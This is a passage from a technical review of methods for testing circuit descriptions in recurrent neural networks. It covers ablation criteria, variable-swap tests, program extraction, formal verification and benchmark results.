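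Suppose one ring tracks movement east, the other tracks movement 60 degrees north of east, and both repeat every 10 metres. Walking 8 metres east moves the first ring by 8 and the second by 4, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. Another 8 metres brings the totals to 16 and 8, so the first ring has wrapped around to 6 and the second is at 8. A unit that responds only when both rings are at chosen positions is active where two sets of stripes cross. Stripes 60 degrees apart cross at the points of a hexagonal lattice, so this unit is a grid unit.

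Earlier pruning experiments had suggested that the grid units were not mainly responsible for tracking position. *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells* (2023) removed units of different types by setting all their incoming weights to 0 and measured the error in location after 20 steps. Dorrell and Whittington recount that networks of this kind could still track their position without grid units, and that a band-like population did the integration.

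Removing whole groups of units can't show how the groups are connected. If removing the band units ruins performance, they might act through the grid units or send the position straight to the output. Cutting only the connections from band units to grid units can distinguish these possibilities because it leaves the band units intact. This carries the same risk of spoofing as zero ablation.

Chu and colleagues built a simplified circuit in which band units form one-dimensional attractors that support grid units downstream. Like ARC's hand-built network with 22 units, this model shows that a mechanism can work but doesn't establish that the trained network uses it. The mechanism also may not describe the brain, since Dorrell and Whittington point to measured connections in rodents that fit a different one, in which the grid cells take part in the integration through partner cells tuned to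 both place and direction.

### Differences hidden by a group label

Grouping hidden units makes the analysis manageable and can reveal functions that single-unit ablation misses, as with the short-range number units in the LSTM language model. It also shows why a network might have several similar units. In the Sokoban network, activity can move only one square per convolution, but copies of a path channel in different layers let a plan advance several squares in a single step.

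The drawback of grouping is that members of a group may differ in ways that affect the algorithm. One channel in the box-right group marks only pushes that end on a target. According to the researchers' informal notes, ablating one entity channel changed what happened in 18 of 20 levels. That effect is much stronger than expected from the group's modest drop in the memory test, though the two ablations may not be comparable. Even units within one channel can differ. In one combined-path channel, the unit at a particular square seems to track the passage of time.

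The kernels vary too. The clear patterns for extending a plan are averages over many kernels, and most of the individual kernels for the box-down channels don't match the ideal pattern. Many are shifted or include an extra square or two. An average weight of 1 could come from two kernels with weights of 1, or from one with a weight of 2 and another with a weight of 0, and in the second case only one of the connections has any effect.

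In the navigation network, the mechanism depends on differences between units in the same group. Each band unit represents a particular position on a particular ring, and the ring works because the connections between units depend on the distance between their positions. A diagram with one box labelled "band units" would show that they integrate velocity but not how. A GRU researcher who finds a useful group therefore still has to compare its members before drawing them as a single part, for example by ablating each one alone and checking whether the errors differ.

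## How to test whether a circuit description is right and complete

Even when there is evidence for the label on each unit or group in a network, the whole diagram still has to be tested, because it can be right about every part it includes and leave out another that matters. The available tests differ in strength.

| Test | What passing it establishes |
|---|---|
| Keep only the diagram, then remove only the diagram | the listed parts are enough for the behaviour, and the rest are not |
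| Swap the values of the algorithm's variables | the parts carry the proposed information and combine as proposed, for the runs tested |
| Replace the network with the description | the description produces the behaviour without help from the network |
| Prove agreement | the description holds for every input in a stated set |

### Keeping only the diagram, and removing it

Let M be the set of all hidden units and D the set in the diagram. F(S) is the network's accuracy when the researcher ablates every hidden unit outside S at every step. The sign \ means "without", and ∪ joins two sets. The three criteria of Wang and colleagues are then as follows.

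```
faithful:   F(D) ≈ F(M)
complete:   F(D \ K) ≈ F(M \ K)   for every set K of units in D
minimal:    for every unit v in D, there is some set K of other units in D
            for which F(D \ K) and F(D \ (K ∪ {v})) clearly differ
```

A complete diagram must respond to damage in the same way as the network. To test this, the researcher removes the same set of components, K, from both and compares their performance. When K is empty, this is the faithfulness test. When K is the whole diagram, the researcher checks that the network's performance disappears.

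Both checks are necessary, as we can show by adding numbers to the earlier example, where units A and B back each other up and unit C does nothing. Suppose the network chooses between two answers, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

| Units still working | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 100 |
| A | 100 |
| B | 100 |
| B and C | 100 |
| C | 50 |
| none | 50 |

A diagram containing only A meets the first criterion, since F(D) and F(M) are both 100%. When the researcher ablates A, the diagram predicts 50%, but the network still scores 100% because B takes over. Adding B to the diagram makes the two scores match for every choice of K. B also passes the minimality test, but only because K may include A. Once A is ablated, removing B lowers the score by 50 points.

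Backups of this kind also appear in trained recurrent networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (Rangamani, 2025) studies a plain recurrent network (not a GRU) with 256 tanh units that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. The network places each number on six circles, one per frequency. On the circle for frequency k, the number a has the angle 2πka/113, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. The readout favours the answer whose angle matches the total.

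In principle, one circle is enough to identify the right answer. But if the score is the cosine of the difference between the two angles, the runner-up on a single circle scores only 0.15% less than the right answer. Using several circles separates the answers more clearly and adds redundancy. Removing any one frequency from the readout left accuracy between 99.4% and 100%.

| Frequencies removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
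|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 100 | 100 | 87.3 | 28.3 | 6.2 | 0.9 |

A diagram with only the last four of the six frequencies would pass the faithfulness test with 100%. Removing four frequencies shows how a completeness test would expose such an omission, because the remaining two still gave 28.3%, far above the chance level of 0.9%.

Rangamani also ran both halves of the test on the weights. Keeping only the 12 largest components of three weight matrices and the 32 largest of the recurrent matrix preserved 100% accuracy. Keeping only the remaining components reduced accuracy to chance. These results are good evidence about which components implement the algorithm. Rangamani calls the description complete, but it doesn't explain how the recurrent weights and tanh combine the two angles. It only shows that the final hidden state contains the angle of the sum, to within about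 2%.

### Small circuits and complete circuits

Researchers often look for the smallest faithful circuit, but "smallest" has several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality using a toy network. The network receives two bits, x1 and x2, and combines the values of its six components with exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Components 1 to 6 hold x2, x1, x1, x1 XOR x2, x1 XOR x2, and 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always x2.

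| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer parts | 1 |

Ablating one unit at a time would mislead a researcher studying the locally minimal circuit. Removing component 2 or 3 alone breaks the circuit, so both look essential, but the circuit still gives the right answer with both removed. Two GRU units that cancel each other's effect would look essential in the same way.

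None of the four grades suits a diagram that has to include backups. In the example with units A and B, the smallest faithful circuit is either unit alone, and the pair fails even the weakest grade because removing one unit breaks nothing. Under Wang and colleagues' criteria, the pair passes and a single unit fails. A search for the smallest circuit therefore tends to delete units that a complete diagram has to include.

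### Choosing the runs behind a mean

Mean ablation removes only what varies among the runs that supply the mean. When Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for completing a sentence with the right name, they calculated the means from sentences with three unrelated names. In the task's own sentences one name always appears twice, so an average over those would have preserved the fact that a name was repeated. They also averaged within each sentence template to keep the grammar intact.

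The same problem arises with time in a GRU. Suppose a researcher ablates a counting unit by replacing its value at each step with its average at that step, taken over runs with the same target position. The unit has nearly the same value at a given step in every run, so the average is the count itself and the ablation removes almost nothing. The runs have to differ in whatever the ablation should erase, so here they need many target positions.

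### Errors that grow with sequence length

In a recurrent network, a small error in one step becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose that ablating the units outside the diagram adds an error e to a stored value at every step, and that a fraction λ of the old error survives each update. The total after T steps is then

```
error after T steps = e × (1 + λ + λ² + ... + λ^(T-1))
```

The table shows the total for e = 0.01.

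| λ | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.57 | beyond the unit's range |

If an error of 0.2 is enough to change the output, all three cases pass a test on 10-step sequences. At 20 steps, only the case with λ = 0.9 still passes.

In a GRU, errors persist longest in the units with the longest memory, because a unit whose update gate stays near 1 keeps nearly all of the error along with its stored value. Regularly rewriting the value can shrink the error. In the hand-built parity network, for example, each flip passes the stored value through tanh(-3·h2), which reduces a small error to about 3% of its size. A researcher should therefore report agreement separately for each sequence length and include sequences longer than those in training.

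### Swapping every variable

The keep-and-remove test doesn't check the labels. For that, the researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a program and swaps each variable's value between runs in both the program and the network, as Grant and colleagues did for counting. The agreement score, or interchange intervention accuracy, is

```
agreement = swaps after which network and program give the same output
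            ───────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
                                  all swaps
```

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that swapping values within a single run only measures ordinary input-output accuracy. Swaps between different runs are a stricter test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example with a network that answers all four of its possible inputs correctly. Four inputs give 16 ordered pairs of runs, and the proposed program has two variables, so there are 32 possible swaps. The network and program agree on 26 of them (81.25%), so the network doesn't solve the task quite as the program describes.

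Testing variables one at a time can miss a wrong label. For example, a test might use two runs of the word-placing GRU and look only at the next word it outputs. The first run has stored "love" and is still a few steps from outputting it, while the second has stored "you" and is about to output it.

| Variables copied from the other run | Program's prediction |
|---|---|
| stored word | neither word appears yet |
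| trigger | "love" appears early |
| both | "you" appears early |

Suppose the units thought to store the word are irrelevant and the word is stored elsewhere. Copying those units changes nothing, as the program predicts in the first row, and the second row doesn't involve them. Only the combined swap exposes the mistake, because the network outputs "love". Waiting until the word is due would also expose it here, but a researcher can't always wait, since the network may overwrite a variable before the output depends on it.

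*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard et al., 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such interactions. When two signals enter the same component, the effect of changing one generally depends on the other, so separate scores for each connection can't fully describe their joint effect. A GRU has this kind of interaction at every step, because it multiplies the update gate by the candidate.

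A combined test can also take each variable's value from a different run, as *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) allows in its definition of a swap. The resulting combination of values may never occur naturally.

The meaning of a test's score depends on how often the test swaps several variables together. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats the score as an average over a stated set of inputs and swaps. One design includes each variable in the swap independently with probability p. For a program with five variables, the tests would divide as follows.

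| Variables swapped | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 59% | 3% |
| one | 33% | 16% |
| two or more | 8% | 81% |

With p = 0.1, more than half of the tests check only ordinary outputs, so a score of 95% could hide frequent failures on combined swaps. Scoring each number of swapped variables separately avoids this problem.

By a standard bound, the measured score lies within ε of the true one with probability 1 - δ if the researcher runs at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) random tests. A margin of 2 percentage points with 95% confidence requires about 4,600 tests. The bound holds only if the researcher fixes the number in advance, because checking repeatedly and stopping when the score looks good makes a lucky score more likely. Asiaee gives alternatives that stay valid at every check. One of them adapts to how much the results vary. In his experiments, which did not involve recurrent networks,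 it needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simplest alternative.

### Matching the network's mistakes

The program's output should match the network's, even when the network is wrong. If the network is right on 95% of ordinary inputs, a program that always solves the task can agree with it on at most 95% of them. A program that is also right on 95% agrees with the network on only 90% if the two make their mistakes on different inputs.

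The network's mistakes are also valuable evidence, because many algorithms give the same outputs on the inputs that the network gets right. If a candidate program also fails where the network fails, that is a reason to prefer it. The description of the LSTM language model falls short on this test, because the model's long-range number units usually held the right number even when the model chose the wrong verb.

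An overall score can hide this weakness because a well-trained network rarely makes mistakes. Reporting a second score for only the inputs the network gets wrong helps, because a program that always gives the right answer scores 0% on them.

### Replacing the network with a program

A swap test leaves most of the trained network running, so the network may supply something that the description lacks. Replacing the whole network avoids this problem. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the replacement with MIPS, a method that turns a trained recurrent network into a short Python program. They used recurrent networks whose update rule and readout are each a small feedforward network, rather than GRUs.

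1. MIPS trains networks of different sizes and looks for the smallest with perfect test accuracy.
2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs, and rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It records the hidden states from many runs and groups them into clusters. Each cluster becomes a state of a finite state machine, so a lookup table can replace the network.
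4. It gives the clusters labels made of bits or whole numbers, then searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table.

For a network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit, the 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four clusters, enough to represent two bits. One bit was the output digit and the other was the carry. The new carry depends on the old carry and the two new digits, and is 1 when at least two of these three are 1, as in addition on paper. Hidden states that represent whole numbers form clusters separated by multiples of a fixed spacing. For example, states at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 along a line are separated by multiples of 1.5, so their labels are 1, 2, 4 and 5.

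MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to write programs from examples. It solved 30 of the tasks but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. The benchmark included only tasks that the recurrent networks had learned perfectly, so MIPS's 30 failures were in extracting the algorithm.

Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. In some networks, the clusters are too noisy, and a few wrong entries in the lookup table are enough to prevent an exact formula, though a person could often still recognise the rule. Other networks don't use separate states. Those that report which digit has occurred most often failed because they keep a continuous quantity, which a finite state machine can't represent well.

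The search for labels also grows quickly. MIPS tries every way of assigning bit patterns to clusters: 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. This may be one reason it solved the parity of the last two and three digits but not of the last four.

A correct program can still be unreadable. When the task was to sum the last five numbers, skipping the second step gave a program with five variables and starting values such as 198 and 483. With that step included, the five variables held the last five numbers. Someone studying a GRU can cluster hidden states in the same way, but much of the rewriting can't be used, because it mixes hidden units together and a GRU's gates act on each unit separately.

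When a replacement only partly succeeds, the lost accuracy measures what the description omits. Two researchers trained an LSTM variant with 113 hidden units on the same addition task as Rangamani's network. They then replaced it with a simpler network that looks up a vector for each of the two numbers in separate tables, adds the vectors, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by the readout weights. All the values came from the trained LSTM, and accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points.

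The researchers then explained only the simplified network, in which both tables repeat periodically, much like Rangamani's circles. Their explanation may be right for most inputs, but it can't account for the missing 5 percentage points, or about 640 pairs if the figure covers all 12,769 possible pairs. The gates are a likely cause, since the simplified version treats them as constant. The researchers also trained the simplified design from scratch, and it learned the same algorithm. This shows that the design can support the algorithm, but the extracted weights are better evidence about the original LSTM.

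### Testing each stage of a description

When a replacement fails, you can't tell from the final accuracy which part of the description is wrong. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes four requirements, called axioms, that test a description stage by stage. Each must hold on at least a fraction 1 - ε of inputs.

- **Component equivalence:** starting from the network's real state, one stage of the description predicts the next state.
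- **Prefix equivalence:** starting from the input, the description predicts the state after any number of stages.
- **Component replaceability:** putting the description's result for one stage into the network leaves the final output unchanged.
- **Prefix replaceability:** replacing all the stages up to a certain point also leaves the output unchanged.

For a recurrent network, each time step can serve as a stage. The description's errors are then corrected at every step in the component tests but build up in the prefix tests. As a result, a description can pass the component tests on both short and long sequences but fail the prefix tests on long ones.

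Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and at most five variables can be true. They found that the first layer reads the clauses, and that 34 neurons in the second layer check possible assignments of true and false to the variables. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the model outputs "satisfiable".

Two sets of labels were tried for the 34 neurons. The simple labels list the assignments that activate a neuron, and the detailed labels also include assignments that reduce its activity. The table shows upper limits on the error rates, at 95% confidence. At these two stages, the component and prefix tests gave the same figures.

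| Error rate (%) | First layer | Neurons, detailed labels | Neurons, simple labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong internal state | 0.004 | 18.2 | 30.9 |
| Changed output after replacement | 4.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The simple labels predict the neurons' states less accurately than the detailed ones, but using them in place of the real neurons changes the output less often, so a researcher who tested only the output would choose the less accurate labels. The low output error rates also depended on setting active neurons to 2, well above the activity threshold of 0.5. Without that boost, the error rates rose to 24.9% for the detailed labels and 13.5% for the simple ones. Despite the name "axioms", these results are statistical and apply to random formulas like those in the test set.

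### Proving an accuracy from the description

A proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has run. A good description makes a proof possible by reducing a vast number of inputs to a few cases. For the hand-built GRU, the claim to prove is that it gives the right parity for every string that begins with A, contains one B and has at most 1,000 digits.

1. After A, unit 1 is at least 0.994. Each digit before B multiplies its value by about 0.99995, so it stays above 0.94.
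2. At a 1 before B, the sum inside unit 2's update gate is therefore at most 10 - (20 × 0.94) = -8.8, so the gate is almost 0 and the stored parity flips. At a 0, at B and at every digit after B, the sum is at least 10, so the gate is at least 0.99995 and unit 2 keeps its value.
3. A step that keeps the value changes it by less than 0.0001. All such steps together change it by no more than about 0.1.
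4. Unit 2 starts above 0.99 in size. A flip from any value of at least 0.89 in size brings it back to 0.99 or more, and the steps between flips can't take it below 0.89.

Unit 2 therefore never has the wrong sign, and accuracy on these strings, of which there are more than 10^300, is exactly 100%. Every step of the proof depends on the diagram, which identifies the two values to track and shows that unit 3 can be ignored. With a vaguer description, the researcher would have to allow for more possible values, and the guaranteed accuracy would be lower. ARC's mechanistic estimates are meant to be as accurate as possible, not to guarantee a minimum.

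### Circuits with formal guarantees

Software can check some guarantees. Hadad and colleagues run the full network and the proposed circuit side by side on the same input. They then use a verifier, a program that analyzes whole ranges of values, to check whether any input in a region makes the two outputs differ by more than a chosen tolerance. If the verifier shows that none does, the circuit is faithful throughout the region.

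They compared this with the usual approach of checking sampled inputs. The test networks were feedforward and either classified images or estimated an aircraft's position. The table's second and third columns show the share of circuits that remained faithful throughout the region.

| Dataset | Sampled (%) | Certified (%) | Average parts, sampled | Average parts, certified | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
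| CIFAR-10 | 46.5 | 100 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2 | 100 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6 | 100 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5 | 100 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Most sampled circuits failed on inputs close to those on which they had seemed faithful. The certified circuits had only a few more parts, but took minutes to find instead of less than a second.

A small change to an input means little when the inputs are separate symbols, as in most of the GRU tasks here, so the same paper's second guarantee is more relevant. It requires the circuit to stay faithful for every value that inputs from a chosen region can produce in the parts outside it, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of ablation value. Hadad and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, combining their two guarantees ensures that adding parts to a faithful circuit never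 breaks it. In that case, a single pass that removes each part the circuit can stay faithful without ends with a subset-minimal circuit.

A researcher can apply such a verifier to a recurrent network by treating each time step as another layer. The verifier can in principle give exact answers for ReLU networks, but tanh and σ require approximate bounds, which may become loose over many steps. A successful check certifies only which parts are sufficient, not whether their labels are correct.

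### When a high score favours the wrong circuit

Faithfulness scores can also rank circuits incorrectly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of same-sized circuits in transformers, using a faithfulness score that measures how close a circuit's output probabilities are to the intact model's. It tested whether the higher-scoring circuit in each pair also matched the model's answers more often on new prompts. On most tasks, these answers included the model's wrong ones.

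With resample ablation, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs among circuits that four automatic methods found in pretrained language models, depending on the method. On a task that involves completing a range of years, zero ablation raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4% for circuits made by editing a published one.

Geng and colleagues attribute many of these reversals to what they call context distortion. Ablation replaces the signals that a circuit's parts normally receive from outside the circuit, so a circuit may score well because it tolerates the replacements rather than because it does what the model does. To test this, they chose 100 reversals and restored some of the original signals without changing the circuits. The score then favoured the better circuit in 96 cases, and in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

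The size of the problem depends on the ablation method. Under resampling, the edited circuits in pretrained models produced 2,879 reversals, but the median loss in agreement was one percentage point, so many were close to ties. Under zero ablation, the median loss was 14 points. The measure of a "better" circuit is also limited, because it too uses resampling and compares answers instead of mechanisms.

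In a GRU, replacing the signals from units outside the diagram would affect the units inside it again at every step. One way to check for distortion is to hold the outside units at their recorded values from the original run, then ablate them a few at a time. If performance collapses when a unit loses its normal value, that unit probably belongs in the diagram, even if it only keeps other units in their working range.

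### Benchmarks with known circuits

The clearest way to test a method is to use it on a network whose circuit is already known. Tan and colleagues say they know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer, so researchers build networks around known programs. To make the transformers in the InterpBench collection, researchers compile a program into weights, then train a new transformer to perform the same computation with weights that look more like those of an ordinary model.

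The ranking problem is easier to see when the correct circuit is known. On one InterpBench task, Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit with altered versions of the same size. Under zero ablation, the altered version scored higher on faithfulness in 71.7% of comparisons, although those versions agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average than the known circuit. Under resampling, the altered version scored higher in only 1.1% of comparisons. Published circuits for real models are a less reliable standard. One for completing Python documentation gave the model's answer only 34% of the time, and several automatic methods found circuits that did better.

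Success on a constructed benchmark may not carry over to ordinary networks. Tan and colleagues trained a program to recognise circuit connections and tested it on 16 new cases. In the median case, it ranked a true connection above a false one about 95% of the time, but they limit their conclusions to constructed models. InterpBench also contains only transformers. A GRU researcher can start with the hand-built parity network, or use Korsky and Berwick's construction to turn any finite automaton into a GRU. These networks would have unnatural-looking weights, but a method that fails to recover their circuits is unlikely to be reliable on a trained GRU.

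### Which tests the networks faced

In the table, "partial" means a test covered only some of the parts, steps or inputs, and a dash means the study did not report the test. Percentages for swaps are success rates, and swaps include edits that add or overwrite values instead of copying them.

| Network | Diagram alone | Diagram removed | Swaps or edits | Replacement | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
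| Three-unit GRU, hand-built | passed | passed | passed, one variable at a time | passed | passed up to 1,000 digits |
| Word-placing GRU | partial: final readout only | partial: group by group | passed for counting and triggering units (84–99.9%) | – | – |
| Repeating GRU, 64 units | – | – | 87% for magnitude edits; subspace swaps failed | – | – |
| Counting GRU, different tokens to read and produce | – | – | 91–95% for the count, using a rotation | – | – |
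| Sentiment networks | – | – | – | failed: linear version far less accurate | – |
| LSTM language model | – | partial: selected units | – | – | – |
| Modular-addition LSTM | – | – | – | partial: lost about 5 points | – |
| Modular-addition plain network | passed | passed | – | – | – |
| ReLU network, 2 units | – | – | – | – | error rate deduced from all cases |
| ReLU network, 16 units | – | – | – | – | failed: no adequate estimate |
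| Sokoban network | partial: solve rate fell by 10.5% | partial: solve rate fell by 57.6% | 86% for box movement, 53% for agent movement | – | – |
| Navigation network | – | partial: groups of units | – | – | – |
| MIPS networks | – | – | – | passed on 32 of 62 tasks | one program proved correct, not its network |
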